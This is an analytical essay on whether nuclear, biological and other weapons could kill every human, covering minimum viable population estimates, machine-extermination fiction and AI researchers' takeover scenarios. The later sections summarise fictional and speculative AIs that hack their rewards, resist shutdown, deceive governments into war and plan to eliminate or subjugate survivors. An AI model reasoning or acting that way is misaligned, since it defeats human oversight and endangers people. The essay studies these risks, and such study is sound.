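# Would Weapons of Mass Destruction Kill Everyone? The Argument in Science Fiction about AI and in Risk Analysis

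## The argument and the meaning of extinction

Weapons of mass destruction are nuclear, biological, chemical and radiological weapons. Human extinction means that no member of *Homo sapiens* remains. Whether these weapons could cause extinction matters to writers of science fiction about hostile artificial intelligence (AI), who must decide what a machine like Skynet, the military computer in the *Terminator* films, would still need to do after a nuclear attack. It also matters to analysts of catastrophic risk, who want to distinguish disasters that could kill everyone from those that would kill most people. Many people in both groups conclude that existing weapons would leave survivors.

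Nuclear weapons are the only weapons of mass destruction with a regular public count. The Stockholm International Peace Research Institute (SIPRI) publishes one each year. Its *Increasing focus on nuclear weapons amid heightened escalation risks* (2026) estimates that nine states held 12,187 warheads in January 2026. About 9,745 of these were in military stockpiles, some 4,012 were deployed with missiles and aircraft, and between 2,100 and 2,200 were on high alert. *Status of World Nuclear Forces* (Kristensen, Korda and colleagues, 2025), a tally that the Federation of American Scientists keeps up to date, gives the same total for 2026. This is weak confirmation, since Kristensen and Korda also work in SIPRI's weapons programme. They warn that state secrecy leaves significant uncertainty in the figures. The world's stock peaked at about 70,300 warheads in 1986.

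### The argument in steps

The argument runs as follows.

1. People are numerous and dispersed. About 8.2 billion of them live across every inhabited continent and on remote islands.
2. Each existing weapon of mass destruction, even in very heavy use, would miss some of them.
3. A small remnant could restore the species.
4. So an agent that wanted everyone dead would need means beyond these weapons.

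Michael Vermeer, a physical scientist at the RAND Corporation, an American research institute, gave a short version of the argument in Scientific American's *Could AI Really Kill Off Humans?* (2025). His team began with the hypothesis that humans are "too adaptable, too plentiful and too dispersed" for an AI to wipe out with any tools it might have. They tried to disprove it and partly succeeded, concluding that pandemics are a plausible extinction threat. The argument therefore depends mostly on the claim that each weapon would leave some people alive, which is an empirical claim that could hold for one kind of weapon and fail for another.

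The argument also has a logical gap, because weapons that each leave survivors might together leave none. Suppose that two disasters each killed 99 percent of people, and that surviving one did not affect the chance of surviving the other. Together they would leave one person in 10,000, or 820,000 people, and a third such disaster would cut that to 8,200. Real disasters would not be independent. People on a distant island may escape both the explosions and the infection, which raises the number of survivors, but hunger after the first disaster would make people more likely to die in the second. The argument therefore needs evidence for the stronger premise that all the weapons combined would leave someone alive.

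The claim that a remnant would survive also depends on an unstated condition, that nobody keeps hunting the survivors. A war ends, and an epidemic runs out of people to infect, but an agent bent on extermination could keep looking. Vermeer makes the related point that an AI would have to continue acting after society began to collapse, because full extinction would require follow-up actions. The "further means" in the conclusion might therefore be a new weapon, or just the ability to keep hunting for years.

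### Three separate claims

Discussions of killer machines often run three claims together:

- Existing weapons of mass destruction would not kill everyone.
- An AI would want everyone dead.
- An AI could find means that would kill everyone.

The first claim is about weapons, geography and human biology, and it can be true even if the other two are false. In that case, a nuclear war between states would leave survivors, and no AI would want to exterminate humanity or be able to. All three claims can also be true, as they usually are in fiction, where the missiles don't kill everyone and the machine builds something else. Someone who shows that a nuclear war would leave survivors has therefore shown nothing about what an AI would want, and has given only limited reassurance about what it could do.

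Vermeer's team asked whether an AI could succeed in killing everyone, not whether it would try. In *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?*, Sienicki and Sienicki (2026) argue that AI could cause catastrophic harm without being malevolent, through badly specified objectives, human misuse or unsafe institutions. This weakens the case for treating the second claim as necessary to the danger. It helps less with the third, since a process that nobody directed at extermination would still have to reach the last islands and research stations without being aimed at them.

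### Extinction, collapse and loss of control

Sienicki and Sienicki distinguish three quite different outcomes that "the end of humanity" can refer to. Their definitions are useful even to readers who doubt that AI will cause any of them.

Extinction, in the strict biological sense, means that no member of the species is left alive. A catastrophe that killed billions of people would not meet this definition if anyone survived, even if the survivors were a few people who could no longer reproduce, although the species would then probably end with them.

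Civilizational collapse is a large and lasting loss of the institutions, industry and technology that sustain the present global society. Sienicki and Sienicki set no numerical threshold for it. A collapse may last for generations and still be recoverable. It becomes irreversible if the survivors permanently lose the ability to rebuild any viable civilization, even one unlike the present one.

Permanent human disempowerment means that people lose meaningful influence over civilization's direction and never regain it, though they might remain numerous and even prosperous. This could happen through an AI takeover, in which one or more AI systems gain lasting control of the world against human wishes. It could also happen gradually, if people hand over decisions one at a time until they have no realistic way to take them back.

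The central point for the present question is that collapse does not imply extinction. People are dispersed, they depend on infrastructure to different degrees, and some can adapt after institutions fail. A process that destroyed global institutions would therefore need, as Sienicki and Sienicki put it, an additional mechanism to eliminate all the survivors. They express the gap as a conditional probability. Let F be some disaster and let Q be the probability that humanity avoids extinction given that F happens. The probability that F happens and extinction follows is then

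P(F) × (1 − Q).

As a hypothetical example, if a disaster has a 10 percent chance of happening and Q is 99 percent, it contributes a 0.1 percent chance of extinction. Evidence that a nuclear war is likely raises P(F) but does not change Q. Sienicki and Sienicki do not estimate Q numerically, and they note that any estimate would need a stated time horizon, since surviving the first decade differs from surviving indefinitely. Their conceptual paper establishes what an argument for extinction would have to show. Determining whether a particular weapon could cause extinction requires physics, climate science and epidemiology.

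Luisa Rodriguez, who studied recovery from catastrophe with funding from the Forethought Foundation, examined much the same quantity. She asked how likely a collapse, once it had happened, was to lead fairly directly to extinction, leaving aside the probability of the catastrophe itself. Some philosophers think the distinction between collapse and extinction matters morally. 80,000 Hours' *Luisa Rodriguez on why global catastrophes seem unlikely to kill us all* recounts Derek Parfit's argument that extinction would be a much greater tragedy than the deaths of even 99 percent of people, because it would also prevent all future generations from existing.

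### How many people a percentage leaves

A mortality percentage alone does not show how many people would survive. The U.S. Census Bureau's *World Population Day* (2026) projects a world population of 8.2 billion in July 2026. Multiplying that figure by the share who survive gives the number of survivors at each level of mortality.

| Share of people killed | Survivors out of 8.2 billion |
|---|---|
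| 90 percent | 820 million |
| 99 percent | 82 million |
| 99.9 percent | 8.2 million |
| 99.99 percent | 820,000 |
| 99.999 percent | 82,000 |
| 99.9999 percent | 8,200 |
| about 99.99995 percent | about 4,000 |

Each nine added to the mortality rate, as in going from 99.9 to 99.99 percent, leaves a tenth as many survivors. To leave only 4,000 people, a catastrophe would have to kill all but about one person in two million. The choice of population estimate makes little difference. IPS's *Planet Earth's Increasing Population of 8 Billion* (2026) gives 8.3 billion, which would add 10,000 survivors at 99.99 percent mortality.

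The table doesn't show where the survivors are, which may matter more than how many there are. If 99.99995 percent mortality fell evenly everywhere, a city of ten million would have about five people left, and most survivors would never meet enough others to form a community. If instead everyone died except the 4,000 people on one island, the survivors would still have families, neighbours and working farms. Catastrophes tend to be uneven, and Rodriguez, interviewed by Wiblin and Harris (2021), thinks some regions would often remain largely unaffected. A global death rate averages over places that fared very differently, so extrapolating from 99 percent towards 100 can mislead in both directions.

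### The smallest population that could last

The figure of 4,000 comes from conservation biology, where a minimum viable population is the smallest group likely to sustain itself over many generations. Below some size, a group can die out through bad luck alone, such as a run of poor harvests, too few girls in one generation, or an accumulation of inherited disease. The biologist Mark Shaffer formally defined the idea in 1981 as the smallest isolated population with a 99 percent chance of lasting 1,000 years despite chance events and natural catastrophes. *Minimum viable populations* (Flather, Hayward and colleagues, 2011) notes that Shaffer called his own thresholds tentative and arbitrary. Later researchers more often accepted a 5 percent risk of extinction over 50 to 100 years, a much easier standard to meet.

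*Minimum viable population size* (Traill, Bradshaw and Brook, 2007) collected published estimates for 212 species and adjusted them to a common standard of a 99 percent chance of lasting 40 generations, allowing for inbreeding and catastrophes. For humans, 40 generations is 1,000 years, at 25 years per generation. The median estimate was 4,169 individuals, with a 95 percent confidence interval of 3,577 to 5,129. The median for the 95 mammal species was 3,876.

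That interval is narrow because it describes the median, and individual species vary far more. When Flather and colleagues reanalysed an earlier set of 102 vertebrate species, the bounds on the estimates ran from 425 individuals to 54,712. They also found that the model Traill and colleagues used to make the studies comparable explained only 6.3 percent of the variation among the estimates, and they concluded that neither data nor theory supported a universal threshold. A published reply, *Minimum viable population size: not magic, but necessary* (2011), accepted that species vary substantially but called it imprudent to ignore the measure for that reason. The critics' point matters more for the question of human survival, because four thousand is a median over other species and nobody has measured the equivalent for people.

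Geneticists reach a similar range using effective population size, which is roughly the size of an idealized population that would lose genetic variation at the same rate as the real one. It is usually much smaller than the actual population, because some individuals leave no offspring and others leave many. *The Ne/N ratio in applied conservation* describes the common "50/500" guideline, which calls for an effective size of 50 for short-term viability and 500 for long-term viability. Some researchers want both figures doubled. *Minimum viable population size and population growth rate of freshwater fishes* cites an average ratio of effective to actual population size of about 0.10 to 0.11 across 102 species. At a ratio of one to ten, the long-term guideline implies about 5,000 individuals, or 10,000 if doubled. The ratio for a surviving human population could be quite different.

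Most of the estimates made specifically for people come from planning for spaceships that would carry many generations of crew. *World ships* (2020) reports that the anthropologist John Moore thought 80 to 150 founders were enough to avoid inbreeding over a voyage of several centuries. Cameron Smith, working from population genetics, strongly suggested an absolute minimum of 10,000, more than sixty times Moore's figure for roughly the same task.

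*Computing the minimal crew* (Marin and Beluffi, 2018) helps to explain why. In its simulations of a 6,300-year voyage, the rules for having children mattered more than the starting number of people. The first simulations used fixed rules based on Moore's, under which women had an average of two children and could give birth only between the ages of 35 and 40. A crew of 150 died out after about a tenth of the journey, and a crew of 14,000 lasted only until around year 1300 of the voyage. Marin and Beluffi then made the permitted number of births depend on the number of people aboard, and widened the age range for parents. The crew of 150 now survived to the end, even though a disaster in year 2500 struck 30 percent of those aboard. With further controls on breeding, a crew of 98 was enough in every simulated voyage, while a crew of 50 under a complete ban on inbreeding failed in about half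 of them.

The time horizon also matters. *Challenges for the human immune system after leaving Earth* describes a simulated Mars settlement that needed only 22 founders, but its target was to keep at least ten people over 28 years. *Minimum Number of Settlers for Survival on Another Planet* (Salotti, 2020) set genetics aside and compared the working hours needed for survival with the hours settlers have. That limit would also apply on a ruined Earth, where a group might be large enough to avoid inbreeding but still have too few people to farm, nurse the sick and repair tools.

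Survivors of a catastrophe would differ from the populations in these models. A ship's crew is young, healthy, unrelated and well supplied, and it follows a breeding plan. Survivors might have none of these advantages, which is a reason to set the minimum well above 98. However, they would have air, soil and room to grow. The animal estimates are for populations that stay small, but a human population that could feed itself might soon grow. A group of 1,000 growing by 2 percent a year would pass 4,000 in about 70 years. Rodriguez, in the interview with Wiblin and Harris, thought that as few as 300 survivors might be able to restore the population, and Vermeer put the minimum at a few thousand.

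Four thousand survivors is a reasonable working threshold, though it is probably more than a single healthy community would need and too few for people scattered across continents. The conclusion does not depend much on the exact figure. A catastrophe would have to kill 99.99988 percent of humanity to leave fewer than 10,000 people, and 99.9999988 percent to leave fewer than 98.

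## Films, novels and games in which machines try to exterminate humanity

In a story, a character can argue that weapons of mass destruction would leave survivors, or the plot can imply it, for instance by having a machine fire its missiles and then hunt for the people they missed. The difference matters to anyone who cites fiction in support of the argument, because a character can give a reason that readers can check against physics and geography, while a plot shows only an outcome the writer chose. The *Terminator* films, the most famous example, mostly leave the argument to the plot. Their characters explain why the war began, but not why so many people survived it.

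### The *Terminator* films

*Terminator* (Cameron, 1982), a prose outline for the first film, imagines a military computer that takes control of bombers and of missiles carrying "nukes and chemicals and germs" and turns them on their makers. Kyle Reese, a soldier who has travelled back from 2026, explains that the computer had decided to end human folly and create its own order, in which humans were obsolete. Arguments that assess each weapon separately are weakest against a combined attack like this one, yet some people survive it. Reese doesn't explain why.

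The computer needs different equipment to kill them. Robots in automated factories build patrol machines, which hunt people through the ruined cities and herd large groups into extermination camps. People hide underground and post dogs at the entrances, so the computer builds Terminators, which wear living human tissue and can pass for people until a dog notices them. By 2026 the computer is losing, and as a last resort it sends a Terminator back in time to kill the mother of John Connor, the resistance leader, before she can conceive him.

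A nuclear attack that kills millions also destroys records, which makes it harder for an exterminator to find people one at a time afterwards. In *The Terminator*, so many records were lost that the computer knows little about Connor's mother except her name, her age and the city where she lived. The Terminator therefore has to work through the Sarah Connors in the Los Angeles telephone directory, cutting open each victim's leg to look for surgical screws.

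The opening narration of *Terminator 2* (1991) says that 3 billion people died on 29 August 1997, according to the screenplay as quoted in a text hosted by the arts organisation Rhizome. The world then had about 5.9 billion people, so the attack kills roughly half of them and leaves nearly 3 billion alive. The toll doesn't include the many more who would presumably die later from hunger and radiation. Even so, far more than a remnant of humanity is alive when the machines of Skynet, the film's computer, start their hunt, so the film is a poor illustration of how close a nuclear war might come to extinction.

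A Russian forum thread, *Пересматривая классику* ("Rewatching the Classics"), quotes the dialogue from the sequel in which a Terminator explains why Skynet started a nuclear war. Skynet's operators panicked when it became self-aware and tried to shut it down. It fired missiles at Russia because it knew that the Russian counter-attack would eliminate its enemies in the United States. This motive is narrower than extermination, since Skynet needed to kill only the people who could switch it off.

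The literary scholar Brians (1995), in *Terminator vs. Terminator*, reads the war more simply, as Skynet's attempt to annihilate humanity. If he is right, the missiles failed and the patrol machines are finishing the job. But if the dialogue is more accurate, the missiles did what Skynet wanted, and exterminating the survivors was an additional goal. The films are about nuclear weapons not being enough to exterminate humanity only if Brians is right, and viewers have to infer his reading.

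### The numbers in *Reign of Steel*

*GURPS Reign of Steel* (1997), David Pulver's sourcebook for the GURPS role-playing game, describes a machine conquest in much more detail. An AI called Overmind becomes self-aware in March 2031, in the computer of a biotechnology firm in Manila. It concludes that humanity will destroy itself within 25 to 50 years. To survive, it decides to speed up the destruction and control how it happens.

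Overmind awakens a dozen other computers around the world, and together they secretly release a series of engineered plagues. In October 2032, amid the panic, a limited nuclear war breaks out among ten powers, including Russia, India, Pakistan and Israel. Missile defences stop much of the attack, and the war directly kills 6 million people. Workers and soldiers become scarce as the plagues continue, so people build automated factories and military equipment, which the machines will later need.

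By the winter of 2033 two thirds of humanity is dead. Most survivors have left the big cities, the worst plagues are fading, and the outlook seems to be improving. Then the machines begin open war in the spring of 2034. The table shows the population at each stage. It assumes a starting population of 8.2 billion, as today, and the figure for 2033 depends on that assumption.

| Date | What has happened by then | People alive |
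|---|---|---|
| March 2031 | Overmind becomes self-aware | 8.2 billion (assumed) |
| Winter 2033 | Plagues and a limited nuclear war | about 2.7 billion |
| About 2037 | Three years of open war | about 40 million |
| 2047 | Ten years of rule by rival machines | 31 million |

On these figures, nuclear explosions cause only about one death in 900 up to the winter of 2033, and the plagues and the disorder around them cause nearly all the rest. The open war kills fewer people than the plagues did, but it kills about 98.5 percent of the people it is waged against. Pulver's timeline implies the argument about survivors through its order of events, in which the plagues thin out the population and prompt the building of the factories, and armed machines then go after the people whom disease has missed.

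The two stages together kill about 99.5 percent of humanity. The 40 million survivors are still ten thousand times the working threshold of 4,000 for a population that could last. After 2037 the killing slows sharply, and the population falls by only 9 million in ten years, or about 2.5 percent a year. At that rate it would take another 350 years to fall to 4,000.

The machines slow down because some want to kill all the survivors and others want to enslave them. To avoid a war over this, they divide the world into 18 zones, each ruled by a single AI. At least four of the rulers, those in Manila, Berlin, Mexico City and Zaire, still want humanity dead. The AI in Denver treats people as disposable labour, the one in Brisbane experiments on them, and the one in London mostly ignores anyone who keeps away from its facilities. An AI that wants to exterminate humanity therefore can't reach most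 of the world's people without attacking another AI. Some rulers secretly help human resistance groups that are making trouble for a rival.

In 2042 a nanotechnology experiment by the Brisbane AI devastates New Zealand and threatens to spread. The machines respond with an accord against activities whose effects might cross a border. Plague and fallout can do so, so the accord restricts the weapons best suited to killing people over large areas. Several AIs resent it, but while it holds they have to rely on slower methods inside their own territory.

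The argument involves a single agent that wants everyone dead. If there are several agents, as in Pulver's setting, people may survive wherever one agent has a use for them or doesn't care whether they live. The setting is no evidence that real AI systems would quarrel, because a role-playing game about resistance needs fighters for the players to control and places where they can hide.

### Machines that keep people alive

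Brians thought the premise of *The Terminator* seemed borrowed from *Colossus: The Forbin Project* (1970). In both films, a defence computer that controls nuclear weapons turns on its makers, but the two computers have different goals. The United States gives Colossus control of its nuclear arsenal and the goal of preventing war. Colossus discovers Guardian, its Soviet counterpart, merges with it and announces that it now controls the world.

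Colossus uses the missiles to enforce obedience. Sci-fi Interfaces' *Colossus / Unity / World Control, the AI* recounts an episode in which the computers demand that their operators restore the link between them. The Soviet side tries to comply but misses the deadline, and a missile destroys an oil complex and kills the people there. Colossus also keeps its chief designer captive and has people build cameras and a loudspeaker to its specifications.

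Colossus offers humanity a choice between peace under its rule and the peace of the grave. To rule, it needs living people who can obey and a threat they believe. The loss of one oil complex is enough to make the threat believable, so Colossus never has to carry out the second option. The film therefore leaves open whether Colossus's missiles could have killed everyone.

In Harlan Ellison's short story "I Have No Mouth, and I Must Scream" (1967), the military computers of the United States, the Soviet Union and China merge into a single mind called AM. It kills everyone on Earth except five people, whom it keeps alive underground to torture out of hatred. Nobody survives through distance or luck, so the story contradicts the claim that some people would escape any attack, although Ellison doesn't explain how AM reached everyone else. Near the end the narrator, Ted, kills the other four to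 release them, and AM turns him into a shapeless creature that can do no further harm. If he still counts as human, humanity is not yet extinct, but it has no future.

### Stories that close off the refuges

Other writers have imagined ways of killing that reach even people in remote places. The best known is in Nevil Shute's novel *On the Beach* (1957), which has no AI in it. The story begins after a nuclear war. Deccan Herald's *Looking the monster in the eye* notes that the fighting stayed in the northern hemisphere and that the story is set in Melbourne, one of the few cities where life goes on. According to Nicoll (2021) in *Five Books Showcasing Humanity's Talent for Self-Extinction*, the combatants used cobalt-clad bombs to make the fallout worse. By 1963 the northern hemisphere is lifeless and the fallout is spreading south.

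In Nevil Shute's *On the Beach*, the air carries fallout to the survivors of a nuclear war, so nobody has to hunt them. A submarine crew searches for signs of life and traces a radio signal to Seattle, where a window blind is knocking a bottle against a transmitter key. The Australians wait, and most of them die quietly. The novel thus contradicts the claim that nuclear weapons would miss some people. Its plot depends on the assumption that fallout would reach every inhabited place and stay deadly for longer than people could survive in any shelter. Researchers had done little work on the worldwide effects of a large nuclear war when Shute wrote the novel.

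Few authors have followed him. In *The Long-Term Effects of Nuclear War*, a survey that reaches the mid-1980s, Brians (2016) found that most writers were reluctant to imagine the death of all humans. Some of those who did had radiation sterilise the species, although most writers realised that a dose that left everyone alive but infertile was extremely unlikely. Others, especially in the 1950s, combined biological with atomic warfare, perhaps because they doubted that bombs alone would be enough, or perhaps because a plague made the story more frightening.

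In Kurt Vonnegut's *Cat's Cradle* (1963), the threat is ice-nine, a form of water that is solid at room temperature and freezes any other water it touches. It is not a weapon of mass destruction in the usual sense. Because it spreads through the ocean, no island is safe from it. Nicoll points out that the chemistry is impossible.

In Greg Bear's novel *The Forge of God* (1987), self-reproducing alien machines that exist to eliminate possible threats to their creators destroy the Earth, which leaves no refuge for anyone still on it. They drop a piece of extremely dense matter and a piece of its antimatter counterpart into the planet, and the two annihilate each other in the core. It is the humans who turn to nuclear weapons, when a desperate military destroys a strange geological formation that the aliens have made. Humanity escapes extinction because a rival group of machines has carried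 away a handful of people, who eventually settle on Mars.

Fred Saberhagen's *Berserker* stories, which began in 1963, focus on persistence. The Berserkers are intelligent war machines that an alien species, the Builders, made to exterminate a rival species. The machines did so, then exterminated the Builders too. Since then they have moved through the galaxy destroying all life, and their bases can manufacture replacements. They come close to being an agent that never stops looking, and they have killed billions of people, but humans live on many planets and fight back. The Berserkers also spare some collaborators, whom they call "goodlife", for as long as they are useful. In the novel *Berserker Kill* (1993), a few Builders turn out to have survived in suspended animation.

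### What fiction can show

In *The Logical Fallacy of Generalization from Fictional Evidence* (2007), Eliezer Yudkowsky, a writer on the dangers of AI, set out the main objection to using such stories as evidence. When he raised the subject of advanced AI, people often answered by mentioning the *Terminator* films. None of them believed the events had happened, but the films shaped the conversation as a precedent would. Part of his objection is that stories don't assign probabilities to events. A forecaster can give an event a 30 percent chance, whereas a novelist has to decide whether it happens, and then decide everything that depends on it.

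*Reign of Steel* has 31 million people alive in 2047, with no margin of error and no estimate of how often the same plan would have killed everyone. Each added detail is another thing that would have to come true, so the detailed version is less likely than a vague one, even though its exact dates and figures make it feel well worked out. The same caution applies to narrative scenarios by people who follow AI research closely, such as *AI 2027* and Gwern Branwen's story about an AI called Clippy.

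Fiction is also a biased sample of possible outcomes. Rottgering (2025), in a thesis on post-apocalyptic fiction, observes that without survivors "there would be no story to tell". Plots about resistance depend most on survivors, because they need enough people to form an army and some chance that they will win. Other stories depend on them less. *On the Beach* begins with survivors but doesn't need any by the end, and Ray Bradbury's "There Will Come Soft Rains" describes an automated house that keeps running after its family has died. Brians mentions other writers who brought in alien observers to look over the ruins, which made their stories much less credible.

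*Avoiding Nuclear War* (Brians, 2016) argues that realistic accounts of nuclear war are too disturbing for a mass audience, which also gives writers a commercial reason to avoid them. Brians writes in *The Short-Term Effects of Nuclear War* that only a handful of authors describe the effects of atomic bombing in detail. The many survivors in fiction are therefore weak evidence that real weapons would leave any, because most writers would have included them regardless. *On the Beach* is no better as evidence that real weapons would kill everyone, because Shute wanted everyone to die and chose a weapon that would do it.

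A story can still expose a gap in a plan without giving a probability. Anyone who claims that an AI could exterminate humanity with missiles should be able to say who would find the people outside the cities, and how, after the attack had destroyed the records. Anyone whose claim involves several AI systems should also be able to explain why all of them would keep cooperating for as long as the killing took. Fiction is good at raising such questions because a writer has to get the characters from one scene to the next. It is less good at showing that a gap would stay open, since some villains overlook a hiding place only because the hero needs one, and a capable machine might find it.

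Brians took little comfort from the survivors in the books he surveyed. He thought they might help readers consider a real danger, since readers tended to dismiss stories without survivors, such as *On the Beach*, as exaggerated. But he also thought it all too probable that a nuclear winter (global cooling caused by soot from burning cities) or some other ecological catastrophe would kill the Earth. In his view, novelists had failed to make that possible fate believable.

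## Scenarios written by AI researchers

Since 2022, several people who study AI have written stories, which they usually call scenarios, in which machines take over the world. Warnings about AI tend to be abstract, and sceptics reasonably ask how a computer program could defeat billions of people, so these writers describe one possible way from start to finish, often with dates and numbers. Four continue until humanity has lost for good.

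The earliest of these scenarios is Gwern Branwen's *It Looks Like You're Trying To Take Over The World* (2022), a short story by an essayist who writes about machine learning. He wanted to stretch readers' imaginations using only the kinds of AI that already existed. Kokotajlo, Alexander and colleagues (2025) tried to predict the future in *AI 2027*, although they admit that much of their scenario is guesswork. Daniel Kokotajlo, the lead author, used to work at OpenAI. He and his four co-authors drew on about 25 tabletop exercises and comments from more than 100 people. They wrote two endings. In the "race" ending, an American company decides not to slow down, and humanity dies.

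Joshua Clymer, an AI safety researcher, calls *How AI Takeover Might Happen in Two Years* (2025) his worst nightmare and says it is not a prediction. The fourth scenario is the middle part of *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (2025), a book by Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute. A SuperSummary study guide recounts the plot chapter by chapter. Scott Alexander, who co-wrote *AI 2027*, reviewed the book on his blog, Astral Codex Ten, and described the middle part as a science-fiction story that Yudkowsky and Soares offer only as an example.

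These writers know one another's work. Clymer thanks Kokotajlo and Thomas Larsen, another author of *AI 2027*, for conversations that inspired his scenario. Agreement among the four scenarios is therefore weaker evidence than it would be if the writers had worked independently.

| Scenario | AI | How people die | People left at the end |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gwern | Clippy | Nanomachines, plagues and a nuclear war | None mentioned |
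| *AI 2027*, race ending | Consensus-1 | Biological weapons, then drones | None |
| Clymer | U3 | Engineered diseases, hunger and war | About 3 percent |
| Yudkowsky and Soares | Sable | An engineered disease, then deliberate killing or the remaking of the planet | None |

### What the machines want

In all of these scenarios, people die because they are in the AI system's way, whereas Skynet, on some readings, sets out to exterminate humanity for its own sake.

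Clippy has learned in training to maximise a numerical reward. It works out that it could set the reward to any value if it controlled the computers it runs on. It also works out that people might interfere with those computers, and that taking over the world would remove this risk.

In *AI 2027*, Consensus-1 is a compromise between an American AI and a Chinese one, and both governments believe it will serve their countries. Its goals come partly from Agent-4, an earlier American system that wants to keep doing research, gain knowledge and influence, and avoid being shut down. Agent-4 cares about human preferences roughly as much as most people care about those of insects. Consensus-1 does people no visible harm for some time. They have cures for most diseases and a generous basic income until 2030, when the AI has filled the space set aside for its factories.

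Clymer leaves U3's final values vague, because they change during training until they bear little relation to what its makers intended. But he makes clear that rival AI systems are growing stronger every day, and that U3 wants to dominate the world's industry before they can. Sable, which learned in training to seek knowledge and use resources efficiently, also worries about rivals.

An AI with goals like these needs safety from human interference, and perhaps land and energy. The collapse of civilization could give it all of these while leaving many people alive, so an author whose story ends in extinction has to explain why the killing continues after the collapse. In *AI 2027*, it continues because people obstruct construction. Gwern suggests a more general reason in a passage about aliens. Clippy thinks the universe is probably empty but can't be certain, and the reward at stake is so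 large that it acts anyway. The same reasoning could send it after a few families on an island, since even a tiny chance that their descendants would interfere might justify the effort of finding them.

### The place of nuclear war

Only Clymer explains directly why his AI, U3, doesn't rely on a single weapon. U3 has engineered diseases that can destroy modern society, but the diseases wouldn't reach the crews of nuclear submarines, or fighter pilots whom the military had rushed into shelters. Those survivors could attack U3's new factories before it is strong enough to defend them. U3 therefore tricks the United States and China into a war, so that they use up their weapons on each other first.

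U3 hopes that this war will become a full nuclear exchange. In Clymer's story, however, officials on both sides hold back because they find the war's origins suspicious. The two sides still fire most of their conventional long-range missiles within two weeks, and U3 then releases the diseases. No one uses nuclear weapons until later, when the United States and China bomb Russian cities after Russia has surrendered to U3.

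In this unusual version of the argument about survivors, disease leaves people alive and nuclear war is supposed to deal with some of them. U3 also cares much more about who survives than about how many do. It is concerned about a submarine crew of about a hundred, because the submarine carries missiles, but hardly at all about millions of starving civilians.

Sable chooses disease for a different reason. It still depends on data centres and the people who run them, and SuperSummary explains that Sable wants to weaken human control while preserving this technology. A nuclear war would presumably wreck the power stations and chip factories too. *AI 2027* doesn't make this argument, but it also applies to Consensus-1, whose factories cover much of the world by 2030. No war breaks out earlier in that scenario because the American and Chinese AI systems, which would rather not fight each other,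 arrange a peace treaty between their countries and merge.

The most conspicuous killers in Gwern's story *It Looks Like You're Trying To Take Over The World* are swarms of nanomachines that devour people, and its other weapons are easy to overlook. The same passage also has a long list of things people are not supposed to do, including leaving nuclear arsenals vulnerable and launching missiles because of a false alarm, followed by the remark that people do them anyway. When a reader on LessWrong, an online forum about reasoning and AI, wrote only about the nanomachines, Gwern replied that the reader had forgotten "the triggered nuclear war" and the plagues, and that people kept missing them.

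Clippy therefore makes a combined attack, like the one in Cameron's outline for *The Terminator*. A month after the story begins, with Earth secure, Clippy turns to the stars and the *remaining* missiles launch. Gwern doesn't say what they carry. Since no people are left to bomb, the missiles may be serving as rockets by then.

No AI in the four scenarios tries to kill everyone with existing weapons alone. The writers may well believe that such an attempt would fail, but only Clymer gives a reason, which is that the survivors could fight back. He does not discuss whether they could restore the species.

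### The last survivors

The plots of the older stories usually depend on survivors. A scenario has no hero to keep alive, so once the machines have won, the author can deal with any survivors in a sentence or two.

In *AI 2027*, an AI called Consensus-1 infects almost everyone in mid-2030, and most people die within hours. Drones then kill the few survivors, such as people in bunkers and sailors on submarines. The scenario gives this last step half a sentence and doesn't explain how drones would find a submerged submarine or open a sealed bunker, how long the search would take, or how many survivors there would be. If one person in a thousand survived, the drones would have to find 8.2 million people.

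The ending is less arbitrary than that half-sentence suggests, because the scenario has already described how the AI could reach the survivors. The special economic zones that the AI runs produce a million new robots a month by the end of 2028. By 2030 its factories occupy large parts of the ocean, and for three months before the attack it covers the prairies and icecaps with factories and solar panels. Distance therefore offers little protection from Consensus-1, which is almost everywhere. The rival AIs also merge before the killing starts, which removes the conflicting aims that saved many people in *Reign of Steel*. A reader who accepts the robot economy has some reason to accept that the survivors die, though the scenario doesn't explain how the AI kills people in bunkers and submarines.

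Consensus-1 also scans its victims' brains and stores the copies for study or possible revival. Later it populates offices with engineered creatures that are to humans "what corgis are to wolves". Neither the copies nor the creatures would count as living humans.

Gwern mentions no survivors. His nanomachines spread and coordinate without supervision, so in principle they could search for survivors themselves. He says physics and chemistry rule out a single tiny machine that can take apart any molecule, and he proposes an ecosystem of simpler machines instead. But he only asserts that such an ecosystem would work, and one LessWrong reader objected that the story skips over the physical labour of building factories to make anything so new. Gwern may have meant the passage only as a sketch, since his main subject is how an AI might become powerful.

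In Clymer's scenario, about 3 percent of humanity is still alive in January 2027. Out of 8.2 billion people, that is about 246 million, roughly 60,000 times the working threshold of 4,000. Many are starving, and they live alone or in small groups. U3's human recruits drive through the empty towns, search the attics and take survivors away in trucks. By 2031 robots outnumber human workers, and U3 could kill the survivors. But it keeps "a grain of morality", and keeping people alive takes few of its resources, so it houses them in large glass domes with gardens and robot servants.

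Clymer's scenario ends with humanity permanently disempowered, and he simply asserts that U3 could have killed the survivors. He is unusually frank about the weakness of this kind of writing. He interrupts the story to say that he was 22, had not studied biology seriously since high school, and was relying on a "superintelligence of the gaps", meaning that an author can fill any hole in the plot by assuming a clever enough machine would find a way. He kept going to see whether he could imagine the details, and he warns that his guesses are probably wildly off.

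The deaths in the Sable story come more slowly. Six months after the outbreak, the disease has killed 10 percent of the world's population, or about 820 million people. Treatments work for a time and then fail, and people keep dying while humanoid robots take over their jobs. The pandemic in the book comes in several waves, according to *Differences between the Sable scenario in If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, AI in Context's notes on a video version. Three years after its creation, while a shrinking population is still working, Sable learns to redesign itself and becomes far more intelligent.

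Machines that build copies of themselves then cover the planet with power plants, and the waste heat boils the oceans. Anyone who survived that would starve when solar collectors replaced the crops, or when a swarm of panels around the sun blocked its light. Yudkowsky and Soares think that Sable would probably kill people deliberately, but in their story everyone would die even if it didn't, because the heat, like the fallout in *On the Beach*, would reach even people whom nobody was looking for.

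Of the four scenarios, this one explains most completely why nobody would survive, because no bunker or island would remain habitable on an Earth without oceans or sunlight. But nobody has built machines like these, and the reader has to accept that an AI could design them within weeks and that they could double in number as often as once an hour. A reader who accepts all this can conclude that everyone would die, but one who doubts it will find no other reason in the story to think the last people would die.

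### Machines that still need workers

An AI that killed everyone too soon might destroy itself, because people currently supply the electricity, spare parts and replacement chips it would need. In the LessWrong discussion, the reader PoignardAzur pointed out that power stations would soon shut down once the nanomachines began killing people, and doubted that Clippy could replace mines, pipelines and nuclear plants with only the robots it could build in a few days. Gwern answered that running some computers takes far less electricity than running those computers and all of human civilization, and that Clippy would then have plenty of time to solve the rest.

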